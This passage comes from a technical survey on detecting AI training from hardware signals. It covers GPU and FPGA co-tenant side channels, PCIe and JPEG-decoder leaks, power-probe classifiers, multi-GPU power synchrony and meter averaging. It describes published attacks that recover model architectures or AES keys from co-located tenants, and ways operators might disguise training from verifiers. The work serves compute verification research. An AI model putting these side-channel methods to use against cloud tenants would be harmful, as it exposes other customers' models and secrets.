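| 2 | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

F1 averaged 85.87% when the classifier was trained and tested with the same number of background copies, and it was no lower with three copies than with one. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check how busy the GPU is and adapt to it. Copies of a single benchmark are a mild form of noise, though, and adapting would be harder on a real server, where the other tenants would run different programs that start and stop at different times.

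This method works only when programs take turns. Under MPS, ordinary computing programs no longer take turns with each other, and MIG prevents programs in one partition from observing the turns in another.

In *TEXAS*, a thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Motta (2026) used two programs to measure competition for particular parts of the chip. One repeatedly reads data through the texture units, originally built for graphics. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory to the small memory inside a multiprocessor. Each slows down when a neighbour competes for the same hardware. Motta ran them one after the other because they would have interfered with each other, then gave both recordings to one classifier. The neighbour therefore had to keep doing the same kind of work throughout both sessions.

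On an RTX 4070, the classifier sorted workloads into five categories, including convolutional networks, transformers and cryptocurrency mining, with an F1 of 0.94. Naming the exact model was sometimes much harder. F1 was 0.96 for telling GRU from LSTM, two network designs for processing sequences, but only 0.63 for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where guessing would score about 0.5. It was also 0.63 for three DenseNet networks that differ mainly in number of layers. The classifier could not tell mining programs apart, because they all keep the memory busy in the same repetitive way.

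Accuracy depends on the GPU as well as on how similar the models are. The same two image generators gave an F1 of 0.76 on an RTX 3050 and 0.81 on an RTX 5070. Motta had to retrain the classifiers for each card because the normal delays depend on the hardware, so an attacker would need access to the same GPU model beforehand. He did not test MPS or MIG, and his cards don't support MIG.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Veiled Pathways*, looked for leaks that remain under those two systems. MPS does not divide a GPU's video and image decoders. On an A100, the researchers trained four image networks with software that decodes JPEG files on the GPU, and measured use of the JPEG decoder every 200 milliseconds. A larger network takes longer to process each batch of images, so the decoder is less busy. Decoder use also rose whenever the job paused training to test its network, because testing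 has no backward pass and so processes images faster. This leak exists only when a job uses the decoder, so it does not affect training on text.

Under MIG, the partitions still share the PCIe link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Miao and colleagues ran twelve language models that kept some of their weights in the server's main memory and fetched them as needed. From another partition, they measured the traffic on the link every 20 milliseconds and identified the model with 93.75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would not have to fetch its weights repeatedly, so it should leave a much weaker pattern.

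A verifier can use Kim and colleagues' method or Motta's only by running a program on the same GPU as the job under inspection, which takes some of the GPU's capacity. Reading the JPEG decoder's usage avoids this, but the verifier would still need the operator's permission to run software on the server.

### Tenants on one FPGA

A tenant on an FPGA can build a power sensor from the chip's own circuits. Two tenants may occupy separate areas of the chip, but they share its power supply. When one tenant's circuit becomes busy, the voltage across the chip drops slightly and electrical signals travel more slowly. The other tenant can send a signal down a long chain of logic elements and count how many it passes in one clock cycle. A lower count means the voltage has dropped because the first tenant's circuit is more active.

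Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?* that this works on a commercial cloud. They rented an FPGA through Amazon's EC2 F1 service and placed such a sensor on it next to a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. They recovered the encryption key from the sensor's readings.

Both circuits belonged to the same researchers, because Amazon rented each FPGA to one customer at a time. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a provider put different customers on one chip. Its target was AES encryption, not a neural network. AES is easier to attack because the attacker can compare thousands of short, nearly identical operations, while an AI accelerator runs a long and varied program. The experiment establishes that a usable power signal crosses from one area of a cloud FPGA to another, but it does not measure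 how accurately an attacker could identify AI workloads.

### What a probe outside the GPU records

Kimpson tested the verifier's side of the problem on an H200. One process served a language model while another trained a model of the same design, and the GPU's driver switched between them. The setup was meant to imitate an operator who hides training, but a GPU that openly does both jobs would produce much the same mixture.

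Training shared the GPU in three runs and was meant to get 25%, 50% or 75% of its time. In the 25% and 75% runs, one process paused between steps to keep to its share. Neither process paused in the 50% run, which was the hardest to recognise. Kimpson compared four detectors on the 50% run and set each detector's threshold using separate recordings of the permitted work.

| Detector | What it learned from | Windows caught in the 50% run | False alarms during token generation |
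|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for isolated jobs | Separate recordings of single workloads | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Classifier with local examples | Training, non-AI work and the declared work on this GPU | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier with more local examples | The same, plus disguised training of other kinds | 100% | 1.5% |
| Model of declared work | Only the declared work on this GPU | 100% | 0.6% |

The classifier for isolated jobs followed the design of Gargiulo and Kulp's single-workload experiment. It did well on recordings like those it was trained on, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933 on held-out groups, but it detected only about one window in 170 in the 50% run.

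A difference in hardware can't explain this failure, because Kimpson recorded the classifier's examples on the same GPU with the same probe. The threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Kimpson fitted another classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and used the standard threshold of 0.5. That classifier caught every window of the 25% and 75% runs but none of the 50% run.

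None of the classifier's recordings came from the inference server in the test, and none contained two jobs at once, so it had no examples of the work it had to tell apart from training. The illustration of equal turns suggests why the 50% run was worse than the others. Without pauses, inference can fill the quiet stretches that the optimiser update would otherwise leave in the current. In the other runs, the pauses probably left moments when one job had the GPU to itself, and those moments would resemble the single-workload recordings.

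The successful classifiers were not trained on shared runs either, but their training data included the server's token generation and the idle GPU, both labelled "not training". The mixed windows differed enough from those examples that the classifiers classified them as "training".

The model of declared work is an isolation forest, which Kimpson fitted to token generation, prompt reading and idling, with no examples of training. An isolation forest repeatedly splits its examples at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual window resembles few others, so it takes fewer splits to separate than an ordinary one and gets a high score. The forest flagged every window in all three shared runs.

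The lowest score in the 50% run was 0.658, narrowly above the threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from resampled recordings, the top of its 95% range was 0.641, only 0.017 below the run's lowest score. Some ordinary token-generation windows (0.6%) also scored above 0.658.

Coarser sharing, in which training and inference took turns in blocks, was easier to test over a long period. In a test on a separate day, training episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The model of declared work ran continuously and detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson did not repeat this continuous test with the two processes running together.

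An alarm from this model means only that the work differs from the declaration. On undeclared non-AI programs, the model was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier built to recognise training raised no alarm. In a data centre with many tenants, that difference could matter more than the detection rate, because a verifier looking for training would have to investigate every new program a customer starts.

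Permitted jobs may also cause false alarms when they share a GPU. Kimpson recorded token generation, prompt reading and idling one at a time. If two permitted programs ran together, their mixture might look as unfamiliar as the mixture of training and inference did. An operator with ten permitted programs has 45 possible pairs, and each pair can divide the GPU in many ways. How practical the method is on shared GPUs depends largely on whether a verifier would have to record the pairs separately, which is an open question.

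The experiment used only one GPU and models with 168 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in current language models, with one run of about 14 minutes per setting. The 100% for the hardest run therefore comes from about 170 windows of a single recording, and a run with another model or batch size could give a different result. Kimpson also measured the three shared runs on data from the development period, so only the false-alarm rates and the continuous test come from the separate test day. The gap between 0.6% and 100% is large enough to show that the choice of examples matters, but it does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed.

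### Which jobs share a GPU

Large training runs may rarely face this problem, because they usually get whole GPUs and would gain little from sharing. Schieffer and colleagues tested various programs by running seven copies of each at once. On average, this completed about 1.4 times as much work as running the copies one after another. Almost all the benefit went to programs that had left the GPU partly idle. Two programs that already kept it busy became slightly slower.

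There are also technical reasons. In synchronous training, all the GPUs must finish a step before the next one starts, so a single GPU that gives half its time to another tenant can delay thousands of others. In a post from the CUDA 11 era, NVIDIA explained that MIG partitions had no direct links between GPUs and so did not support training across several of them. *Flex-MIG* (2025) proposes a way to run one job across several partitions, but still limits itself to small and medium-sized models. It excludes jobs that fill a GPU or need more than one, such as long pretraining runs.

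*An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) describes jobs that request only part of a GPU as common in today's data centres, partly because demand for inference rises and falls. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) measured the unused capacity that such jobs could fill in a university's GPU cluster, with readings every 100 milliseconds. Half of the jobs on the cluster kept the multiprocessors busy for less than 5% of the time on average, and more than 70% used under a fifth of the GPU's memory.

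These figures measure idle capacity, not sharing. A university cluster is also a poor guide to a company that trains frontier models, because students and researchers run many short experiments, while the company has strong financial reasons to keep its GPUs busy. The share of production GPUs with several tenants could be much lower than the idle capacity would allow, and it probably varies widely between operators.

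For a verifier looking for large pretraining runs, sharing a GPU is a minor problem compared with the size of the run. Sharing matters more on GPUs that serve small models or handle irregular traffic, where a fine-tuning job could use the capacity left over by inference. It also matters for rules that cover small training jobs, since those are the ones that fit beside another tenant. For cloud customers, exposure depends on whether strangers can run programs on the same chip, and a customer who rents the whole GPU avoids the neighbours described here.

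## One job spread over many GPUs

A large training run occupies thousands of GPUs, so each GPU's trace contains only part of the job. The problem is reversed when tenants share a GPU, because one trace then contains several jobs.

Memory is the main reason for dividing the work. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, needs about 16 bytes per parameter in a common training set-up. These bytes store the weight in two precisions, its gradient (which the optimiser uses to update the weight) and two running averages. The total is 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of twenty H200 GPUs before the model processes any text.

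### Ways of dividing the work

*Data parallelism* puts a copy of the whole model on every GPU and gives each copy different training examples. Each GPU runs its own forward and backward passes, then the GPUs average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so every copy gets the same update. A sensor on one GPU records the same sequence of layers as in single-GPU training, plus the exchange.

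*Sharded training* also gives each GPU different examples, but does not store everything on every GPU. In its fullest form, called fully sharded data parallelism or ZeRO-3, each GPU keeps only a slice of the weights, gradients and running averages. The GPUs collect a layer's weights from each other just before they need them and discard them afterwards. The trace still covers every layer, with more communication in between, but each GPU updates only its own slice. A milder form, ZeRO-1, divides only the optimiser's data.

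*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must combine their partial results within every layer, so engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest. One GPU's trace contains every layer but only a fraction of the arithmetic.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. The software splits each batch into micro-batches so that later GPUs can start before earlier ones have finished. A sensor on one GPU records the same few layers repeatedly, with idle gaps while the pipeline fills and drains.

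*Expert parallelism* is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens move between GPUs. Each GPU's load depends on how many tokens its experts receive, so its trace can differ from other GPUs' traces and change from step to step.

Large runs combine several of these methods. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared such combinations on 32 H200s, 64 H100s and 32 AMD MI250s. The table applies four of the paper's 32-GPU layouts to GPT-3, on the assumption that the software divides the model's 96 layers evenly.

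| Layout on 32 GPUs | Layers that one GPU runs | Share of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor 8, fully sharded 4 | 96 | One eighth |
| Tensor 8, pipeline 4 | 24 | One eighth |
| Tensor 2, pipeline 16 | 6 | Half |
| Pipeline 32 | 3 | All |

The layout also changes the power draw. Go and colleagues found that layouts with many pipeline stages generally kept the GPUs busier and reached higher peak power, while layouts that relied on tensor parallelism drew less power and spent more time communicating. Dense models spent more than half of their GPU time on computation, but communication dominated in mixture-of-experts models, which sent many small messages in an irregular pattern. Two runs of the same model with different layouts can therefore produce quite different traces, and a classifier fitted on one layout may do worse on another.

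### Architecture recovery from a partial trace

Data parallelism and sharding preserve the sequence of layers that architecture recovery relies on. Tensor parallelism also preserves the sequence but changes the matrix sizes. With an eight-way split, even an attacker with perfect measurements would find matrices with one eighth of their true number of entries.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers across GPUs, so a probe on one GPU misses most of the layer sequence. With sixteen stages, it records six of GPT-3's 96 layers. Six may be enough to work out the design of a layer, since a language model repeats nearly the same layer many times, but the number of layers is harder to find. The GPU runs its six layers again for every micro-batch, so the attacker would have to distinguish six layers repeated sixteen times from 96 layers in a row. Probing one GPU from each stage would help, if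 the attacker knew which GPUs were running the same job.

Communication between GPUs can also make it harder to tell where one operation ends and the next begins. Maia and colleagues found these boundaries from brief moments when the GPU went idle, and waiting for another GPU can create similar moments. Like Xiao and colleagues, they recorded networks that ran on a single card, so neither group's results show how much accuracy is lost when a model is split across GPUs.

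### Reading the network traffic

Distributed training also creates traffic between machines, a side channel that a single GPU lacks. In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang used this traffic to recover the architecture of neural networks during data-parallel training. Their machines sent gradients to a parameter server, a central machine that combines them and returns updated weights. To save time, the training software (MXNet) transfers each layer's data as soon as it is ready. An observer can therefore infer the number and sizes of the layers from the pattern and volume of the traffic, without reading its contents.

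The traffic pauses during much of the forward pass, because the machine has already received its new weights and has no gradients to send yet. Dai and colleagues located this pause, then used power readings from the processor and memory to find its exact start and end. They used the same readings, taken every 50 microseconds, to separate the layers and identify each one's type. The attack recovered the layers' settings with more than 90% accuracy and still worked when other programs on the machine used a lot of memory or bandwidth.

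Dai and colleagues trained small image networks and did not test GPUs. The attacker also has to observe the traffic and run a program on the same physical machine as the victim. Large GPU clusters typically use all-reduce instead of a parameter server, and their software often combines the gradients of several layers into one transfer, which would make it harder to tell the layers apart. The attack may therefore recover less from a modern language-model run.

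A verifier may only need to see traffic alternate with silence, a pattern that should survive these changes better than the layer sizes. But Dai and colleagues recorded only training, so their experiment does not show whether inference on several machines would look different. Kimpson and colleagues mention that a verifier could use network taps to monitor data exchanged between chips, but note that the verifier would have to trust either the operator's staff or hardware under the operator's control.

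### A rhythm shared by all GPUs

Splitting a job across GPUs makes the model's layers harder to identify but can make training easier to recognise. In synchronous training, the GPUs wait for each other at every step, so they all compute and then exchange results at the same time. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that this synchronisation prevents their power swings from averaging out.

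In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA showed the effect in a production job on racks of H100 servers. A GPU's power came close to its rated maximum during computation and could fall almost to idle during communication. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, meaning cycles of a third of a second to five seconds, but a cycle can last tens of seconds depending on the size of the job.

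Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned published figures of this kind into a model. They wanted to know whether training could disturb the electricity grid. Their model gives each run an iteration cadence f₀ between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and the length of each step varies a little:

step length = 1 ÷ [f₀ × (1 + ξ)]

Here ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, so at a cadence of 1 Hz most steps last between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The GPUs compute at roughly full power for 55 to 80% of each step. For the rest they communicate, and power falls by an average of 30%. In the model, fine-tuning has a slower cadence, between 0.3 and 0.7 Hz, and power falls by 80%.

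Ko and Zhu had no measurements from a large AI facility, so they took the cadence from reports of grid disturbances near 1 Hz, the share of time spent computing from studies of individual GPUs, and the 30% drop from earlier work on power swings. Later field measurements suggest that the true range of cadences is wider. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. This is slower than any training run in Ko and Zhu's model, but within their range for fine-tuning.

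The depth of the drop is more uncertain. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80% during communication and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might alternate between 35 and 7 megawatts. For a 700-watt GPU, that is a drop of 560 watts, compared with 210 watts for a 30% drop. Part of the difference may come from software that lets a GPU communicate and compute at the same time. Go and colleagues describe how this software breaks large exchanges into small pieces and runs them alongside calculations, which fills some of the low-power periods. According to Choukse and colleagues, most data-parallel jobs still have a substantial synchronisation step at the end.

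A single GPU doesn't have to wait for other GPUs, and its rhythm is much weaker. On a fully loaded A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed power by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. Gargiulo and Kulp detected the optimiser update on one GPU, but it appears mainly as a weakening of very fast fluctuations, which has little effect on average power. Their result is therefore little help in predicting how strong the rhythm of a large run will be.

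### How swings and noise add up

If N GPUs all change their power by A watts at the same moment, their total power changes by N × A watts. Each GPU's power also fluctuates separately, with a standard deviation of σ watts. If these fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel, because some GPUs are above their average while others are below. Their variances add to N × σ², so the standard deviation of the total is only √N × σ watts.

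For example, if the power draw of 1,000 GPUs rises and falls together by 300 watts per GPU, a figure between the two estimates above, the total swing is 300 kilowatts. If each GPU's power draw also fluctuates independently by 100 watts, those fluctuations add up to about 3 kilowatts.

| GPUs | Common swing | Independent fluctuations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 W | 100 W | 3 |
| 8 | 2.4 kW | 0.28 kW | 8 |
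| 1,000 | 300 kW | 3.2 kW | 95 |
| 100,000 | 30 MW | 32 kW | 949 |

The ratio grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, so a larger job can help a verifier. The first row is only a baseline for the arithmetic, since a single GPU has no communication phase and its power would not swing by 300 watts.

The calculation assumes that all the GPUs change power at exactly the same time, but pipeline stages start and finish their work at different moments. If the timing offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one tenth of a step, the total power keeps about 82% of its main once-per-step swing. At three tenths of a step, it keeps only 17%. The shared wait at the end of each step limits how far the GPUs can drift apart, but total power may still swing less in a deep pipeline than in a data-parallel job of the same size.

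Inference usually lacks a common clock. Each copy of a model serves its own requests, so the combined fluctuations of M independent copies should grow in proportion to √M. Even within one copy, the serving software adds and removes requests after every generated token, so Kimpson and colleagues expect no single characteristic frequency. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that inference does not create the repeated facility-wide fluctuations that training does. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares traditional data-centre work with training, using heat maps in which each row is a GPU. The traditional work produces a random pattern, while training produces bands across the whole cluster.

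The shared rhythm can change speed during a run. The slowest GPU sets the pace, so one overheating chip or congested network link delays all the others. Kimpson and colleagues cite production studies in which such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. In one extreme case in Go and colleagues' cluster, a server power failure slowed GPUs by a factor of more than four and disrupted the whole training pipeline. A detector tuned to a fixed cadence could miss such a run even though the GPUs remain synchronised.

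### What multi-GPU measurements show

The best test of the N-against-√N argument comes from Vercellino and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100s each. They kept the work per GPU constant and recorded power every 0.1 seconds. Going from 2 to 16 servers should multiply the standard deviation of total power by eight if the GPUs vary together, but only by about 2.8 if they vary independently. The standard deviation rose linearly with the number of servers, as expected if the GPUs vary together.

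This supports the argument up to 64 GPUs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the iteration cadence, because the standard deviation covers the whole session, including slow changes that affect every server, such as the roughly three minutes of loading at the start. Vercellino and colleagues also calculated the totals by adding up GPU and processor readings, not with an outside meter, so the totals leave out fans and losses in the power supplies.

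Power can also swing when GPUs run inference in lockstep. In the same study, training of the image generator Stable Diffusion paused now and then so that the model could generate test images. Power across 16 servers fluctuated between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, particularly during these tests. That is a difference of 36 kilowatts, or about 560 watts per GPU. Generating images involves no backward pass or optimiser update, so a large swing shared by many GPUs shows that they are working together but does not prove that they are training at that moment.

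Two other sets of measurements were sampled too slowly to show a one-second rhythm. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power of a server with eight H100s, read once a minute through the power distribution units in its rack. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) adds benchmark runs on several servers, with readings about every two seconds, which can only show cycles longer than about four seconds.

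Slow readings still show how much the level of power reveals:

| Work on the eight-GPU server | Median power |
|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW |
| Fine-tuning with Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW |

Changing the batch size alone shifted the image classifier's power draw by almost 1.6 kilowatts. The language model drew nearly the same power as a stress test that only multiplies matrices. A verifier with one power reading a minute could tell a busy server from an idle one but, judging by Latif and colleagues' figures, often couldn't tell from average power whether the server was training.

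Power planning at large operators provides indirect evidence of synchrony. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel and colleagues of how many extra servers an operator could safely connect to the same supply. Training clusters left only about 3% spare capacity, because the servers reached their peaks together. Inference clusters left about 21%, even though single servers also had high peaks. These measurements come from real cloud data centres, so they show that the difference also occurs outside benchmarks. The comparison does not measure how regularly the peaks recur.

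### A shorter optimiser update

The optimiser update, the clearest sign of training in Gargiulo and Kulp's single-GPU recordings, may become much shorter in a large run. Its duration depends mainly on how much data the GPU has to read from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 112 gigabytes of training state at 16 bytes per parameter, and an H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second:

- On one GPU, 112 GB ÷ 4.8 TB/s is about 23 milliseconds.
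- Sharded over 64 GPUs, each one reads 1.75 GB, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

These figures are estimates that no experiment described here has measured. They include only the time to read every byte once. The GPU also has to write the new values, and some software passes over the data several times, so real updates probably take longer in both cases. The ratio of 64 should change less, unless the fixed time needed to start each operation makes up most of the update.

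A probe with microsecond resolution could record an event lasting only 0.4 milliseconds, but a method designed for longer updates could miss it. Gargiulo and Kulp's dip measure averages the signal over 20 milliseconds. If the fluctuations weakened to 40% of their usual strength for only 0.4 milliseconds, that average would fall by about 1%.

Tensor and pipeline parallelism also shorten the weight update, because each GPU holds fewer weights. Plain data parallelism does not, since every GPU still updates the whole model. In most layouts the GPUs exchange gradients just before updating, so the quiet stretch in a trace may be mainly communication. A classifier trained on single-GPU recordings has no examples of this pattern and might classify the pause as a longer update or as something unfamiliar.

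Long training steps cause a separate problem. Kimpson follows Gargiulo and Kulp in counting a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete optimiser update. If steps last longer than five seconds, many windows from a training run would correctly be labelled "not training", so a classifier could score well while missing most of the run. A verifier of large runs would have to label windows by the job they belong to instead.

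### Telemetry from servers with up to eight GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest test of a training detector on several GPUs. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, on servers with up to eight GPUs. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised. Of the 446 that were not, 72 used data parallelism and 152 used fully sharded training with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

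The researchers sampled nine NVML counters once a second, covering PCIe traffic and the GPU's power, temperature, utilisation, memory and clock speeds. For each 30-second window, they calculated 166 features, including averages, spreads and measures of repetition. They then used a random forest with 400 trees to classify whether the GPU was being used for training.

Accuracy was 98.2% over all GPU models and workloads. Windows from the same run were never split between the training and test data, but different runs of the same program could be. Rahman and Tajdari also ran a harder test, using only ordinary workloads, in which they left one workload at a time out of the training data. Accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6%, so the classifier had learned more than how to recognise particular programs.

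The result for multi-GPU training is even higher, at 99.6% or more, but the test was narrower. It covered four families of disguised data-parallel training, with six variants in all, and no tensor or pipeline parallelism. The researchers left each family out of the fitting data and measured how much of it the classifier still detected. This figure is recall, so it does not account for false alarms on multi-GPU inference.

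Rahman and Tajdari attribute the good result partly to communication, writing that the classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of fully sharded training. NVLink is the fast direct connection between GPUs in a server. None of the nine counters measures this traffic, and they also list NVLink throughput among the signals a future monitor could add. The classifier may have picked up communication indirectly, for example through drops in power or utilisation, or through the PCIe counters. Refitting the classifier without those readings would test this explanation, but the detection rates do not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

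The classifier probably does not rely much on a one-second rhythm either, because one reading a second is too slow to capture it. Accuracy was 98.15% even with five-second windows, which contain about five readings of each counter, too few to establish a rhythm. Most of the information must therefore come from levels and short-term changes, such as how much memory the job uses and how steadily it draws power. The physical argument about synchronous swings and this experiment thus support different ways of detecting training.

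No run used more than one server. Inside a server, GPUs communicate over NVLink, while traffic between servers passes through PCIe and a network such as InfiniBand, which is usually slower. In a job spread over several servers, communication would therefore take up more of each step, and the PCIe counters would record more of it. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive for this reason, and the swings in Vercellino and colleagues' data give this some support. But nobody has yet run this classifier on telemetry from a job with hundreds or thousands of GPUs, so it is unknown how well it would distinguish training at that scale from inference on a model that also needs several servers.

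### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. In this form of training, a language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers requires the same prefill and decode as serving a chatbot. Only the later part of the cycle has a backward pass and an optimiser update.

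Some systems use the same GPUs to generate answers and to train on them. If they generate for five minutes and then train for one, a perfect classifier would label five sixths of the windows "inference", although the purpose of the whole job is to train a model. The GPUs' common rhythm would also disappear for minutes at a time, because answers differ in length and the GPUs finish them at different times.

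Other systems generate answers on one group of GPUs and train on another. A sensor in the first group would record only inference throughout the job. The clearest difference between this group and one serving a public chatbot might be the regular arrival of new weights, which would show up more in network traffic or memory activity than in power.

The experiments above do not settle this case. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs consist of supervised training, distributed training and LoRA fine-tuning, and Vercellino and colleagues used standard benchmarks for fine-tuning and image generation. Researchers must decide what the correct label is before they can measure accuracy on reinforcement learning. The generation phase would count as part of training under a rule based on how models change, but as inference under a rule based on the type of computation, so the same classifier could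 score well under one rule and badly under the other.

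## What a rack or facility power meter records

In a synchronous training run, the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together, often about once a second. A meter on a rack or at a building's grid connection could record this pattern without anyone opening a server. But power supplies, distribution equipment and sometimes energy storage sit between the GPUs and the meter, and the meter averages the power before reporting it. Any of these can weaken the pattern, and some can remove it.

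### From the GPU to the meter

The fastest fluctuations in power draw disappear first. Gargiulo and Kulp made a preliminary recording at 100 million samples a second on the cables that feed their GPU and found little signal above 1 MHz. The chip switches far faster than that, but capacitors on the board supply the short bursts of current it needs.

The next stage is the power supply, which converts the building's alternating current into the direct current that servers use. Many AI racks group their power supplies into power shelves. According to Choukse and colleagues, a data-centre GPU may exceed its rated power for around 50 milliseconds, as long as its one-second average stays within the rating. Designers usually keep these peaks from passing beyond the rack's power supplies. An optimiser update lasting a few tens of milliseconds would probably fade here too, so a meter on the building's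 side would miss the clearest clue in single-GPU recordings.

A power fluctuation that repeats every second is slow enough to pass through an ordinary power supply. NVIDIA measured a power shelf in a GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. With the older type of power supply, the power drawn from the building rose and fell much as the rack's consumption did.

After that, the wiring and distribution units mostly add loads together. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern at the rack, across the data centre and at the grid connection. The meter also picks up more equipment at each level. A constant load, such as lighting, raises the average without changing the swing. Cooling and other jobs vary over time, so they can make the rhythm harder to find.

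### How often meters report

Operators install power meters mainly for billing, finding faults and planning capacity, none of which requires frequent readings. *WattScope* (Guan, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) treats one reading every five minutes as typical for server and rack meters. The facility's management system collects the readings through standard protocols such as IPMI and Redfish. Electricity companies likewise compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes.

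The newest AI racks have more sensors, but their logs are not necessarily faster. NVIDIA lists measurements for individual circuits and power shelves in its management software for GB200 racks, and NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how to collect power readings from H100, H200, B200 and GB200 systems. An example set-up in NVIDIA's *Observability Stack Configuration* collects measurements every 30 seconds, although an operator can choose another interval. The rack distribution units that sample 4,000 times a second but report once a second already have the hardware to report faster.

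Slow logs still contain some information. Uptime Institute notes that when large clusters save checkpoints, which they do regularly, their power falls steeply and recovers tens of seconds later. A log with a reading every 20 or 30 seconds could capture some of these pauses. In a five-minute average, a 30-second pause that halved the power would lower the reading by only 5%, a drop that many other events could also cause.

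GPUs' built-in sensors are faster, but they also have errors. *Part-time Power Measurements* reports an error of roughly 5% of the reading, or 35 watts at 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA claimed a fixed 5 watts. The error comes mostly from variation between the small resistors that the sensors use to measure current. It matters when a verifier adds up energy, but it hardly affects the search for a rhythm, because a sensor that reads 5% too high also makes every swing in power look 5% larger.

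Timing errors are more harmful. On NVIDIA's older Volta and Pascal GPUs, the reading updates every 20 milliseconds but averages power over only 10 milliseconds, so the sensor misses half of what happens. A pattern that repeats every second is still visible despite these short gaps, but the default reading on an H100 removes it by averaging over a full second, however often software polls the sensor. The "instant" reading avoids this, and *PowerSensor3* dates NVIDIA's support for such readings to a driver update in May 2023.

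Research instruments sample much faster than rack or facility meters. Kimpson sampled one GPU's current about 200,000 times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled about 10 million times a second, which is three billion samples for every reading in a log that records once every five minutes.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that a cluster's power rises and falls smoothly at a frequency *f*, and that each meter reading is the average over the past τ seconds. The share of the swing that remains is:

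|H(f)| = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

A training run that completes nine steps in ten seconds has a cadence of 0.9 Hz. If the meter averages over half a second, πfτ is 1.41 and sin(πfτ)/(πfτ) is 0.70, so 70% of the swing remains. If it averages over one second, πfτ is 2.83 and the ratio is 0.11, so 11% remains. A 300-kilowatt swing would shrink to 210 kilowatts in the first case and 33 in the second.

The reason is that a one-second window contains nine tenths of a full cycle, so the high and low parts almost cancel. At exactly 1 Hz they cancel completely:

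| Cadence | Average over 0.1 s | Average over 0.5 s | Average over 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 Hz | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 Hz | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1.5 Hz | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Averaging over a long interval τ leaves at most 1 ÷ (πfτ) of a power swing at frequency f. At 0.9 Hz, this limit is about 1.2% for a 30-second average and 0.12% for a five-minute average. The five-minute average leaves at most 360 watts of the 300-kilowatt swing.

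Real power traces are closer to a square wave than to a smooth one, because computation and communication alternate abruptly. A square wave consists of a main frequency and several higher ones. Averaging usually weakens the higher frequencies more, so a slow meter also loses the sharp edges.

### What slow sampling does

How often a meter takes readings is separate from how long it averages. A meter can represent a rhythm correctly only if it takes more than two readings per cycle, so at one reading a second it can represent only rhythms slower than 0.5 Hz.

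A faster rhythm still appears in the readings, but at the wrong frequency, an effect called aliasing. If the rhythm is 0.9 Hz and the meter takes one instantaneous reading a second, nine tenths of a cycle pass between readings, so each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the pattern than the one before. After ten readings, the meter is back where it started in the pattern. The log therefore shows a smooth wave that repeats every ten seconds, or at 0.1 Hz, with the full height of the original swing.

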